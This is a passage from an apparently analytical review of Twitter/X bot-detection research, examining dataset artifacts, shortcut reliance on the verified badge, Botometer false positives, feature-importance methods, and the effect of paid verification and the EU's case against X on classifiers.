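| Stock-2018 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| TwiBot-20 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Rtbust-2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Gilani-2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

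The two best results are probably due to overlap between the datasets. Cresci-2015 and Cresci-2017 contain the same bought followers, so when one was left out, many of its bots were still in the training data. Cresci-2017 also overlaps with Yang-2013, and the same researchers built both Cresci datasets with similar methods.

Hays and colleagues explain Midterm-2018 the same way, as the work of one research group. This is less convincing, because Yang and colleagues made that dataset and Cresci's group made the other two. The bots in Midterm-2018 may just be easy to separate from the humans. Yang and colleagues' metadata model reached an AUC of 0.99 on the dataset without being trained on it.

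The forest made different kinds of errors on different datasets, which the averages don't show. For TwiBot-20, the published accuracy, F1 score and account totals imply that it caught about a third of the bots and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the humans. For Yang-2013, they imply that it caught nearly all the bots but wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the humans.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the bot

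A milder explanation for these results is that the datasets contain different types of bot. There is no reason to expect a model trained on fake followers to recognise spammers. If this explanation is right, the remedy would be to train a separate classifier for each type, as some detectors do.

Hays and colleagues tested this by grouping the datasets by type and training shallow trees to predict which dataset an account came from. This should have been nearly impossible for spammers if every spammer dataset were a fair sample of spammers in general. Instead, a tree using at most four yes/no tests per account identified which of seven datasets a spammer came from with an accuracy of 0.97. That figure probably overstates the tree's performance, because Pronbots-2019 is much larger than the other sets and a tree gets many accounts right by recognising it alone. Balanced accuracy, which gives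 each dataset equal weight, was 0.75, compared with less than 0.15 for guessing. For the two sets of bought followers, a single test distinguished them with a balanced accuracy of 0.94.

The questions were about details such as whether the account had liked any tweets, how many accounts it followed and whether it posted in Italian. Human accounts were harder to match to their datasets, but a tree still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.43 on six datasets, compared with less than 0.17 for guessing. So even two datasets of the same type of bot came from different narrow groups of accounts, and adding more datasets collected this way would not necessarily produce a representative sample.

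A model can also infer an account's label by recognising which dataset it came from. Of the 14 datasets that Yang and colleagues compiled, six contain only bots or only humans. If the training data include these six, a model can learn to label accounts as bots because they resemble those in Pronbots-2019, or as human because they resemble those in the celebrity dataset.

Researchers disagree about which fields to distrust. Reubold, Escher and colleagues (2022), in *How to Protect the Public Opinion Against New Types of Bots?*, left out username length and profile descriptions because they considered them artifacts of particular bot families. They kept follower counts and account lifetime, which they regarded as behaviour. But both of these fields depend on how researchers collected the accounts. One response is to use training methods that try to suppress differences between datasets, as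 in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026).

### Retweet bots that were neither new nor hyperactive

Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2021), in *Characterizing Retweet Bots*, used purchased retweets to find bots, so the labels did not depend on anyone's idea of what a bot looks like. Another researcher had set up a Twitter account with no followers, posted dull tweets and paid vendors for 100 retweets of each. Nobody else had much reason to retweet them. Elmas and colleagues collected 862 of the retweeting accounts that Twitter had not suspended and added 5,332 suspended accounts that had retweeted the same posts as these bots. They compared the bots with 27,622 accounts that earlier datasets had labelled human.

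The accounts were not especially new when they became active. About 70% of the suspended ones were created within four days in October 2013, but most of these did not become active until April 2015. The others mostly dated from 2009 to 2013 and began retweeting heavily in March 2017. Many of these seem to have been real people's accounts that were hijacked, and 33 owners posted that they had been hacked.

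The bots were also less likely than the humans to post heavily in a single day. On its busiest day, a typical retweet bot posted 25 to 40 times, perhaps because the vendor set a limit. Only 16% of the bots ever posted 50 times or more in a day, compared with 42% of the humans. Other researchers had used 50 posts a day as the threshold for identifying bots. Applied to each account's busiest day, that threshold would catch 16% of these bots and correctly pass 58% of the humans, for a balanced accuracy of 37%.

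Follower counts were no more reliable. About 57% of the suspended bots had more followers than accounts they followed, and a similar share had over 100 followers.

The bots behind these figures came from a few vendors, and other vendors may work differently. The human accounts came from the benchmark datasets and share their peculiarities. They also included celebrities and verified users, so they may be more active than ordinary people. Elmas and colleagues conclude only that some bots lack the expected signal, not that creation date is useless.

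The creation date, picture and followers of a hijacked account come from the person who opened it, and the account was a bot for only a few months. A classifier trained on the account's whole history may also learn to treat long inactivity as a sign of a bot. Elmas and colleagues note that Botometer consistently classifies inactive accounts as bots.

### Newcomers, quiet users and other false positives

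A classifier that has learned to associate bots with few followers, few likes and recent creation dates is likely to mistake people who have just joined or rarely post for bots. Most evidence about whom detectors misclassify comes from studies of Botometer. Botometer also uses posts and network links, so these studies cannot show which feature caused a given error, but they do show who is at risk of being misclassified.

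Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. They chose mostly easy cases, such as members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and self-declared bots. They then resampled the accounts to simulate a population of 15% bots and applied a high threshold of 0.76 that an earlier study had used.

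At that threshold, 41% of the accounts Botometer flagged were human, and it missed about 80% of the bots. In a population of 100,000 accounts, it would flag about 3,000 bots and 2,100 humans, although those humans are only about 2.5% of all the humans. When the human accounts were all German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human.

With the same bots, the AUC was 0.93 when the human accounts were US politicians and 0.77 when they were German politicians. Scores also changed over time, and 27% of the self-declared bots crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once in the three months.

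Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians that Botometer had wrongly flagged. Botometer's developers had suggested that some German politicians might use automation, but only one of the 27 did, to copy her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had been largely inactive.

*Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (Gallwitz and Kreil, 2022) reports similar errors among public figures. In 2018, Botometer gave 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5. By 2019, its error rate for Congress had fallen to 0.4%, but it flagged 12% of the Nobel laureates tested and 17.7% of Reuters journalists. Gallwitz and Kreil suggest that the rate for Congress may have fallen because the developers had added those accounts to the training data as humans. If so, the drop is little evidence that Botometer became more accurate for other people.

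The researchers also examined ordinary accounts that Botometer had flagged. In the first sample, they scored 521,991 followers of German political parties, and 51.8% exceeded the 0.76 threshold. They inspected every 2,500th flagged account by hand, 109 in all, and found no bots. More than 20% of these accounts had posted only once. When the researchers opened a new account and posted one tweet, Botometer gave it a score close to the maximum. Long inactivity seemed to be another main cause of high scores.

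The second sample came from a study of posts about vaccines, which had counted 197,971 accounts as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil sampled 132 of them and could still examine 121. They judged 116 to be human with no sign of automation, including a paediatric nurse and several medical researchers, and found at most five harmless bots.

Cresci and colleagues object that public figures are a poor test sample because social media teams often run their accounts, which don't resemble those of most users. The error rate among public figures could therefore be higher or lower than among users in general. This is a fair objection to the figures for Congress, Nobel laureates and journalists, but it does not apply to the two samples of flagged accounts, which came from party followers and people who had posted about vaccines.

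They also complain that Gallwitz and Kreil had no published labelling rules and changed their criteria. For example, Gallwitz and Kreil counted people who cross-post through apps as human, although Cresci and colleagues count partly automated accounts as bots. Gallwitz and Kreil also left suspended accounts out of some analyses. These choices affect the results only slightly. Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight accounts in the party sample that posted through apps, and if all eight were counted as bots, about 100 of the 109 accounts would still be human. In the vaccine sample, 116 of the 132 accounts would still be human even if all 11 missing accounts were bots.

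The inspection itself is the weaker point, because people often fail to recognise modern bots. A hijacked account like those Elmas and colleagues studied would look human because its profile once belonged to a person. The samples also contain only flagged accounts, so they cannot be used to estimate how many bots Botometer missed. Cresci and colleagues also point out that tests of one detector cannot support the claim that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed".

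Gallwitz and Kreil describe similar experiences at two research teams with less at stake in the dispute. One team, studying attitudes to mask-wearing, found no bots among 500 Twitter users it checked by hand, although Botometer had flagged 29 of them. The other, studying attitudes to vaccines, checked 68 accounts with high Botometer scores and found that only one was automated.

These errors can distort research as well as inconvenience the people misclassified. Researchers often remove suspected bots before studying a debate, and Hays and colleagues warn that the results will be biased if the reason for removal, such as too few likes or a new account, is related to the topic. In the sample of German party followers, removing everyone above the threshold would have discarded about half the audience. Judging by the accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected, more than a fifth of those discarded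 would have been people who had tweeted only once.

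## Why a model leans on one field, and how to measure the dependence

Flawed collection and labelling let misleading patterns into the data, and the learning algorithm can then lead a classifier with 20 or more inputs to depend heavily on one of them. Although they work differently, decision trees and neural networks both tend to favour a field that is simple and strongly related to the label.

### The badge in a decision tree

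A decision-tree algorithm splits accounts into groups to reduce impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels in a group are. Gini impurity, a common version, is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of accounts in the group that are bots. It is 0 if all the accounts have the same label and 0.5 if half are bots. The algorithm tries each field and cut-off, takes the size-weighted average impurity of the two resulting groups, and keeps the split that reduces impurity most.

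The table applies this to 100 accounts. The badge figures are those worked out above for TwiBot-20, and the profile-design figures are invented.

| Group | Bots | Humans | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 55 | 45 | 0.495 |
| Verified | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Not verified | 55 | 18 | 0.372 |
| Default profile design | 35 | 15 | 0.420 |
| Customised design | 20 | 30 | 0.480 |

Splitting on the badge gives an average impurity of 0.27 × 0 + 0.73 × 0.372 = 0.271, a drop of 0.224. Splitting on the design gives 0.450, a drop of 0.045, so the tree splits on the badge first.

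The algorithm then looks for the next split among the 73 unverified accounts. Suppose 5 of the 27 verified people kept the default design, which leaves 10 of the 18 unverified people with it. Splitting the 73 accounts by design lowers the overall impurity by about 0.001, roughly a thirtieth of the reduction it would have given as the first split. The design seemed informative mainly because verified people tend to customise their pages. If the badge were missing from the data, the algorithm would use the design as a partial substitute.

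A random forest spreads its splits more widely across fields. With the usual settings, each split is chosen from a random subset of fields, about the square root of the total number. With 24 fields, the subset has four, so the badge is unavailable for five out of six splits and the trees often use related fields instead.

### Gradient descent and the easiest signal

A neural network starts with random weights, and gradient descent changes them in small steps that reduce the errors on the training accounts. With the usual loss function, each account's effect on a step is proportional to 1 minus the probability the network currently gives its correct label. At the start, that probability is about 0.5, so this factor is about 0.5 for every account.

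The verified badge is a single 0 or 1, so a network can learn to use it quickly. Once the network gives verified people a 98% probability of being human, the error on each of them is only 0.02, and weight updates scale with that error. An account scored at 50% has an error of 0.5, as much as 25 verified people combined. The network could still have learned about people in general from verified users' posts and habits, but those accounts now barely affect its weights.

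*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In one experiment, researchers added an artificial feature to images and trained a network on them. The network classified the altered images perfectly, including ones it had not trained on, but failed on the original test images.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a simpler case, with two groups of points on a plane. When a narrow gap separated the groups along the horizontal axis, a network learned to use that axis and ignore the vertical one. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding standard safeguards against overfitting did not help.

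The paper defines feature A as starving feature B if making A stronger lowers the trained network's response to B. It proves that this happens in a simplified network with two linked features of unequal strength. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the first paper does not explicitly show the gradients shrinking step by step.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives a formula for how fast a network learns each feature. In its simplified setting, the share of the error along a feature that remains after training time t is e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly that feature drives the network. If λ is ten times larger for one feature than for another, the error along the stronger feature has fallen to 1% of its initial value when 63% of the error along the weaker one remains.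 In a linear network, λ is larger for features shared by large clusters of similar training examples, such as the verified people in TwiBot-20.

The imbalance can persist after training ends. If two unrelated clusters contain 90% and 10% of the examples, and each is centred one unit from the origin with a variance of 1, Lim and colleagues' formula gives the larger cluster's feature a final weight of 0.47 and the smaller one's 0.09. If the examples within each cluster were identical, both weights would be 1, so the imbalance depends on the spread within the clusters as well as their size.

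*Sometimes less is more* (2026) defines a feature's predictivity as the share of examples in which it agrees with the label, and describes more available features as easier for a model to extract and use. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) found that a model can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one. In TwiBot-20, the badge is both highly predictive and highly available, since it agrees with the label for 82% of accounts and the network receives it directly as an input.

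More data can help, but only under certain conditions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the bits needed to describe a model and the bits needed to correct its predictions for every example. Suppose a model that analyses posts takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the badge rule but saves 0.2 bits per account. It needs fewer bits in total once there are more than 10,000 accounts. In tests on coloured handwritten digits, networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features as the data grew, much as the theory predicted.

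But this would not stop a model trained on TwiBot-20 from using the badge. The labelling rule makes the badge informative within the dataset, and it would remain so even if researchers collected a million more accounts in the same way. A model could use other features as well, but ignoring the badge would make its predictions worse.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that the usual practice of training on small random batches favours strictly correct features over misleading shortcuts, while training on all the data at once favours shortcuts. The same objection applies, because no batch from TwiBot-20 contains a verified bot, so training includes no counterexample to the rule that verified accounts are human.

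Most of these experiments used images or artificial data. They make it plausible that neural bot detectors over-rely on the badge, but they cannot show how much any particular detector does.

### Metadata in graph networks and language models

Detectors that analyse posts or links between accounts usually also use metadata. *Identifying social bots via heterogeneous motifs based on Naïve Bayes model* (2025) reports that most recent deep-learning detectors use it.

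A graph neural network represents each account as a node with a list of numbers describing it, and repeatedly updates those numbers using the numbers of neighbouring nodes. In *BotRGCN* (2021), the initial list combines encodings of the profile description, the posts, numerical fields, and yes/no fields such as the badge. *TwiBot-22* gave several of the other graph detectors in its comparison the same starting features. The *BSG4Bot* detector (2024) also uses numerical and categorical metadata.

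So an account's badge can affect how such a network classifies the accounts around it. Hiding the badge of the account under test would not fully remove the influence of badges on its classification, because its neighbours' badges would still affect it through the graph. This may matter particularly in TwiBot-20, where many verified users probably follow one another.

Metadata can also enter a detector as text. *BotRGCN* does this with the profile description. A developer could also write out the rest of the record, such as "not verified, 12 followers, joined 40 days ago", and give it to a language model along with the posts. *LGB* (2024), which combines a language model with a graph network, describes recent text-based detectors that add user attributes to the content of posts. Writing the verification badge as a word does not weaken its relationship with the label, so a language model fine-tuned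 on TwiBot-20 could learn the same shortcut.

### Fields that stand in for the badge

A proxy feature is a field that carries much of the same information as another, so a model can still use one if the other is removed. Paul, Khattar and colleagues (2019) show in *What sets Verified Users apart?* that the legacy badge had many proxies. They tried to predict which Twitter accounts were verified, using 231,235 verified and 175,930 unverified English-language accounts and about 494 million of their tweets.

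Each unverified account was chosen to have a follower count within 2% of a verified account's, so the model could not just pick the more popular accounts. It still reached an accuracy of 98.9% and an AUC of 0.99. Its inputs included profile counts, a year of activity, writing style, topics and Botometer scores. Six features were enough for an AUC of 0.9, and profile metadata alone gave more than 0.88. The strongest predictors were the number of public lists an account was on, a neutral tone and an authoritative style. Using only the topics of the posts, verified status could be identified with 88% accuracy.

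Bot datasets rarely match accounts by follower count, so the badge is probably even easier to guess in them. As with the masked badges in verified-2019, a model trained on TwiBot-20 without the badge could still identify many of the verified accounts from their list memberships or follower counts.

### Impurity importance and Shapley values

The corpus Katyal used is a useful test case because 46% of its humans have a badge, compared with 1% of its bots. It contains 2,432 English-language Twitter accounts from 2017–2018. Reviewers labelled them by looking at profiles, so they may have considered the badge.

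Katyal computed 24 metadata features in five families to test how well a detector could work without post text, which language models can rewrite. A random forest of 300 trees reached an AUC of 0.977 with these features alone. Adding 12 features from the biography and one post raised it only to 0.981.

To see which fields the larger model used, Katyal calculated impurity importance, which adds up the drops in impurity from all the splits on a field and scales the fields' totals to sum to 1. Account age ranked first at 0.141, and the number of accounts followed ranked second at 0.117. The badge ranked only ninth, at 0.047, although it differed more between humans and bots than almost any other field Katyal compared.

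The badge may score low partly because impurity importance tends to favour fields with many possible cut-offs, as Hooker and Mentch (2019) note in *Please Stop Permuting Features*. An account's age can be split at hundreds of points, but a badge at only one. Importance is also divided among related fields, especially in a forest where the badge is often unavailable. A low score for the badge is therefore weak evidence that the model makes little use of it.

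A high score does not show that a field is a good sign of automation. Katyal measured every account's age up to 1 January 2018, so account age, the top-ranked feature, is the creation date in another form. On average, the humans joined in mid-2011 and the bots in early 2014.

SHAP, which Lopez-Joya and colleagues applied to their TwiBot-20 model, is based on Shapley values. For each field, it measures how much adding that field to different groups of the other fields changes the prediction, then averages the changes. To do this, it must estimate what the model would predict if some fields were unknown.

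A method that measures a field's importance by leaving fields out has to fill the gaps with other values. If it takes them from randomly chosen accounts, it creates unrealistic combinations, such as a celebrity's follower count on a newly opened account. If it uses values that fit the known fields, it can give credit to a field the model never uses. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, illustrate this second problem with a linear model that uses one field and ignores another that is correlated with it. For a correlation of 0.9, their formulas give the used field an importance of 0.39 and the ignored one 0.20, when the correct values are 1 and 0. In a bot detector, this way of filling gaps could give the badge credit that belongs to list memberships, or the reverse.

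Shapley values also depend on what the model learned from its labels. Shevtsov, Tzagkarakis and colleagues (*Identification of Twitter Bots Based on an Explainable Machine Learning Framework*, 2022) trained a detector on accounts that had posted about the 2020 US election. They labelled an account as a bot if Botometer and another tool, BotSentinel, both gave it a high score, or if Twitter had suspended it. List memberships had the most influence on their model, which reached an AUC of about 0.98 on held-out accounts.

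The analysis describes that model, but it cannot show whether being on few lists is a sign of automation or of whatever raises a Botometer score. The researchers also trained models on profile features from public bot datasets, and these reached an AUC of only about 0.61 on the election accounts.

### Shuffling a field

Permutation importance measures how much a trained model's performance drops when a field's values are shuffled among the accounts. Shuffling the badges in TwiBot-20 would reduce the accuracy of the badge rule from 82% to about 52%, because 27% of both bots and humans would then have one. It would not change the accuracy of a model that ignored the badge.

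The result is harder to interpret when a model uses several related fields. Shuffling can give a verified badge to an account with three followers, a combination that hardly occurs in the training data, so the model's prediction for it may be arbitrary. Hooker and Mentch compare this to measuring the importance of pregnancy by including pregnant men.

They tested for the problem on simulated data with ten features whose true effects they knew. Two of the features had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Random forests and neural networks gave these two a higher permutation importance than three other features with exactly the same effect, and often ranked them above one with a larger effect. When no features were correlated, the ranking was right.

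Shuffling values only among similar accounts avoids these strange combinations but understates the importance of correlated fields. In Zhu and Apley's linear example, it reduces a field's measured importance to 1 − ρ² of its true value, where ρ is the correlation with another field, or 19% when ρ is 0.9. Since other features predict the legacy badge so well, most similar accounts would have the same badge status, and shuffling among them would change very little.

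### Retraining without the field

A developer can also remove a field, retrain the model and compare the results. Katyal removed one family of features at a time, retrained the metadata-only forest and tested it on 730 held-out accounts. With all 24 features, the forest's AUC was 0.9809.

| Family removed | Number of features | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rates based on account age | 5 | −0.0103 |
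| Follower and following counts and ratios | 5 | −0.0058 |
| Profile completeness, including the badge | 6 | −0.0013 |
| Structure of names | 7 | −0.0012 |
| Ratio of posts to likes | 1 | +0.0018 |

Removing the badge and the five other profile-completeness features lowered AUC by only 0.0013, less than the standard deviation of 0.003 across folds in Katyal's cross-validation. On this corpus, then, a developer could leave out the badge with almost no loss in AUC.

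But the original forest may still have relied on the badge, because the retrained forest is a different model that could learn to use other features instead. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect. The two measures can also disagree about the same feature. The ratio of posts to likes had the fourth-highest impurity importance in Katyal's larger model, but removing it from the metadata-only model slightly improved the result.

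Suppose dana_48201973, which 83 of 100 trees classified as a bot, gains a badge and 40 of those 83 trees change their vote. Its score falls from 0.83 to 0.43, and the forest now classifies it as human. In a forest retrained without the badge field, gaining a badge would not change the account's score. The two forests could have the same AUC on old test data and still behave differently when accounts like this one gain badges.

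### The flip test

The flip test measures how much a model depends on one field. A developer changes that field in the test accounts, leaves the rest alone and counts how many predictions change. Flipping the badge would change every prediction from the badge rule and none from a model that never uses the badge. Hooker and Mentch describe a similar method that plots the prediction for one example as a single feature varies.

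The test should count the two kinds of error separately. Removing the badge from verified people shows how many the model would mistake for bots, and adding it to bots shows how many would escape detection. Katyal's published tests do not include this one, so the forest's dependence on the badge remains unknown, even though the loss from retraining was small.

Counting changed predictions can miss a large effect. If removing the badge raises a person's bot score from 0.05 to 0.45, the label stays the same at a threshold of 0.5, but a small change elsewhere in the profile could now change it. Also recording the average change in score would reveal the effect.

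When the changed field is a count, the developer also has to update every feature derived from it, or the test will use an account that could not exist. If the developer changes dana_48201973's follower count from 12 to 12,000, its follower-to-following ratio must change from 0.02 to 20 and its daily follower gain from 0.3 to 300.

Like shuffling, flipping a badge can produce combinations of features that were rare in training. This is a weakness when explaining the model's decisions on ordinary accounts, but less so when predicting what would happen if a platform gave badges to different people. Proxies are a more serious problem. A model trained without the badge will always pass a flip test on it, even if it uses list memberships to identify the same people. A developer could test for this by changing the badge and its likely proxies together. Hooker and Mentch similarly recommend removing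 or shuffling pairs of features jointly and then retraining.

### The one-question rule as a baseline

A rule that asks one question about each account shows how accurate a classifier can be on a dataset while using very little information. Hays and colleagues recommend that researchers train simple, interpretable models alongside complex ones. In Katyal's corpus, classifying every unverified account as a bot would be right for about 69% of accounts, compared with 92% for the metadata-only forest. The forest must therefore use much more than the badge, unlike the TwiBot-20 models that barely outperform a badge-only rule.

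Account age might provide a better rule. If the ages in each group roughly followed a bell curve with Katyal's averages and spreads, a single cut-off near 1,850 days would correctly classify about 78% of the humans and about 78% of the bots. This rough estimate suggests that the creation date is at least as much of a concern in this corpus as the badge.

The forest may also not transfer well. When Katyal applied it to a public sample of 100 accounts from TwiBot-20, only 16% scored above 0.5, although 56% of the labelled accounts in that dataset are bots. The sample had no labels, so its true share of bots is unknown. Katyal nevertheless took the results as tentative evidence of transfer, because the highest-scoring accounts looked like bots.

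Researchers can screen fields in a similar way before training any model. In *Bias in the Shadows*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this for classifiers of encrypted network traffic. They ranked the fields by an adjusted version of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. They then examined the highest-ranked fields by hand and tested the effect of masking them. In TwiBot-20, knowing whether an account is verified removes about 41% of the uncertainty about its label, so such a screen would probably flag the verified badge.

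Wang and colleagues stress that a high score is not enough to make a field a shortcut, since a good predictor would also score highly. They argue that every shortcut must have some association with the label, but this holds only for fields considered one at a time. If a high number of posts indicated a bot among new accounts and a person among old ones, the two effects could cancel out. The number of posts would then score close to zero on its own, and a one-question rule would also fail to detect it.

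## What happens when a platform changes what a field means

A platform can change a field for every account at once, whereas a flip test changes it in a few hundred test accounts. A classifier trained before the platform's change keeps the weight it learned from the old records. Twitter changed the verified badge in this way starting in late 2022, and researchers, journalists and regulators documented the change closely enough to estimate its effect on a classifier.

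### The legacy badge

Twitter introduced the badge in 2009, after a rise in impostor accounts. X's *Legacy Verification policy* required an account to be authentic, notable and active. Owners proved authenticity with a government identity document, an official email address or a link from an official website. Proof of notability varied by category, and Twitter could, for instance, ask a candidate for office for five recent news articles. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) add in *Account Verification on Social Media* that many categories required an account to be among the top 0.05% in its region by followers or mentions. This helps explain why Paul and colleagues could predict the badge so well from the rest of an account's record.

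Twitter's verification rules kept out many bots, even though Twitter did not test applicants for automation. Newsfeed, parody and fan accounts were ineligible, as were accounts that bought or sold followers. The low share of verified bots in Katyal's corpus is therefore probably not just an artifact of labelling. While Twitter screened applicants, a legacy badge was evidence against some kinds of bot.

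The legacy rules also changed. Fortune (2021) reports that Twitter paused the programme in 2017, after an outcry over its verification of an organiser of the white supremacist rally in Charlottesville. It revised the criteria in 2020, and in January 2021 it began applying them to the 360,000 accounts that already had a badge, some of which lost it. Feng and colleagues collected TwiBot-20 in the summer of 2020, and collection for TwiBot-22 started in January 2022, so the badges in the two datasets reflect different rules.

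### Paid verification

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022. Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024), in *I can say I'm John Travolta…but I'm not John Travolta*, tracked verification policies on eight platforms from April 2022 to August 2023, and their record shows how quickly Twitter's changed:

- On 9 November 2022, Twitter began selling the badge to any user for $8 a month, with no identity check.
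- On 11 November it paused sales, after subscribers had used the badge to impersonate others.
- On 12 December it resumed them, now requiring a working phone number and 30 days of activity. It also introduced separate badges for companies and governments.
- On 5 January 2023 it began giving priority to posts by verified accounts.
- On 1 April 2023 it ended the legacy policy.

The best-known impostor posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Xiao and colleagues report that Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account. Twitter then planned to accept only accounts at least 90 days old but later lowered the minimum to 30. The 40-day-old account dana_48201973 would have met the second limit but not the first.

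For the first months of paid verification, posts from legacy and paid accounts carried the same blue badge. On 20 April 2023, Twitter removed the badge from legacy accounts whose owners had not paid, according to AARP. Fortune (2023) reports that Musk thought the old badge had become a "corrupt" status symbol for celebrities and reporters.

A year later, some accounts got the badge back. According to Fortune (2024), Musk announced that any account followed by more than 2,500 verified subscribers would receive the paid features, including the badge, for free. Some recipients complained that they had never wanted the badge.

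The current conditions are still far looser than the legacy ones. X requires a display name, a profile photo, a confirmed phone number, activity in the past 30 days and no signs of deception or spam. According to its help page, the badge does not mean the company has checked the owner's identity. When an owner changes the account's name or photo, X also removes the badge until staff have reviewed the account again. A classifier could therefore score the same person differently before and after a new profile picture.

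Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also opened its badge to paying users in February 2023, but Powers and colleagues found that it still required government identification. A badge on Facebook no longer shows that its owner is well known, though it still shows that someone presented an identity document. A classifier that had learned to treat the badge as a sign of fame would do worse after this change, but one that treated it as a sign of a real person might not.

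### The European Commission's case against X

The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits platforms from designing their interfaces in ways that deceive users. The European Commission opened proceedings against X under the Act in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings on 12 July 2024. In *Commission sends preliminary findings to X* (2024), the Commission objects that anyone could subscribe to become "verified", which made it harder for users to judge whether an account was authentic. It also cites evidence that malicious actors had abused the badge.

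On 5 December 2025 the Commission confirmed these findings and fined X €120 million. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) lists three infringements, which concerned the badge, X's archive of advertisements and researchers' access to public data.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) records X's defence that people generally knew what the badge had come to mean. X also questioned the value of a survey in the Commission's evidence and pointed to shortcomings in the legacy system. In a passage quoted by Tech Policy Press, the Commission found that X had replaced advance identity checks with a status for "anonymous paying subscribers".

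Bloomberg's *Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026) reports that X had proposed remedies by March 2026. In the European Economic Area, X now calls badge holders "Premium" instead of "verified" users, but the eligibility rules are the same as elsewhere. X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support the challenge.

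The case is about whether the badge misleads people, and its outcome will not restore the field's old meaning. A blue badge on X currently records a subscription.

### What the API returned

Twitter's API originally gave each account's badge status in a single yes/no field, "verified". In December 2022 Twitter added a second field, "verified_type", with four possible values: "blue" (for paying subscribers), "business", "government" and "none". "None" covered both accounts without any badge and legacy accounts that had not moved to one of the new types.

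Xiao and colleagues recorded this transition using a random sample of 15 million English-language tweets from October 2022. In November, just before the change, they looked up the badge status of the accounts that had posted the tweets, and they checked the same accounts again on 10 January 2023. After they discarded deleted accounts and the few whose legacy status had changed, 2.85 million remained.

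| Legacy badge | New type: blue | Business | Government | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 23,300 | 288 | 14 | 2,810,000 |
| Yes | 438 | 1,930 | 353 | 19,800 |

Two months after Twitter first sold the blue badge, about 54% of the accounts that had it (23,300 of about 43,500) had bought it without having been verified under the old rules. A program that read only the new field would have grouped 88% of the legacy accounts with accounts that had never had a badge. The effect on a detector therefore depended on which field it read, and a dataset collected in those months mixes two meanings of the badge unless it includes both fields.

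The table also shows that only 438 of about 22,500 legacy holders, or 2%, had paid to subscribe by January. If none of the others had subscribed before April, 88% of legacy accounts would have lost their badge altogether.

Xiao and colleagues examined 157 subscribers with the new badge and 173 legacy verified accounts by hand. They found that 36% of the legacy accounts belonged to journalists, compared with less than 1% of the subscribers. Subscribers' accounts were about as old as unverified ones, while legacy accounts were much older and had more followers. Badges on young accounts with few followers were rare in older training data but became common after the change, so a classifier trained on that data now has to score many accounts unlike most of its training examples.

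Old archives are less of a problem, because each stored post includes its author's badge status from the time of posting. Researchers can still use a detector trained on data from 2020 to study other posts from that year.

### One badge in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of the error when a classifier keeps the old weight. In odds form, it is:

odds of "bot" after seeing the badge = odds before × (share of bots with a badge / share of humans with a badge)

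In Katyal's corpus, 1% of the bots and 46% of the humans were verified. Learning that an account is verified therefore multiplies the odds that it is a bot by about 0.02 (0.01/0.46).

Suppose the rest of an account's record makes it ten times as likely to be a bot as a human, a 91% probability of being a bot. A badge multiplies those odds by 0.0217, which lowers them to 0.22:1 and the probability to 18%. At any ordinary threshold, the classifier labels the account human.

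Lowering the bot probability for accounts with a badge was reasonable while Twitter screened applicants. If bots and people are now equally likely to have a badge, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the badge should leave the probability at 91%. But a classifier trained on the old data will still give 18%, and a bot's operator can get that score for $8 a month.

The calculation assumes that the badge is independent of the other evidence among bots and among humans, taken separately. This was not true of the legacy badge, because accounts that had it usually also had many followers and list memberships. A classifier that also uses those fields may already have counted part of the same evidence, and would then give the badge less weight. The drop from 91% to 18% is therefore closer to the worst case than to the average.

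The same classifier also makes the opposite error, labelling people who lost their badge as bots. In Katyal's corpus, 99% of the bots and 54% of the humans had no badge, so not having one multiplies the odds of "bot" by 1.83. Suppose a journalist's other fields give her a 40% probability of being a bot, or odds of 2:3. With the legacy badge, the classifier lowers that probability to 1.4%. After April 2023, without the badge, it raises it to 55% and labels her a bot at a threshold of 0.5, although her behaviour has not changed.

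That penalty was wrong for most people even before the change. Only about 0.8% of the accounts that Xiao and colleagues followed had a legacy badge. If 0.8% of humans and no bots have a badge, not having one multiplies the odds that an account is a bot by 1.008, which is almost no evidence. The factor of 1.83 comes from a corpus in which nearly half the people were verified.

The correct ratio for the paid badge is not known. Xiao and colleagues' rates do not separate bots from humans. Musk argued that a fee would reduce the number of bots, and it may reduce some kinds. Badges for 1,000 accounts would cost an operator $96,000 a year, which makes little sense for accounts that exist only to inflate someone's follower count.

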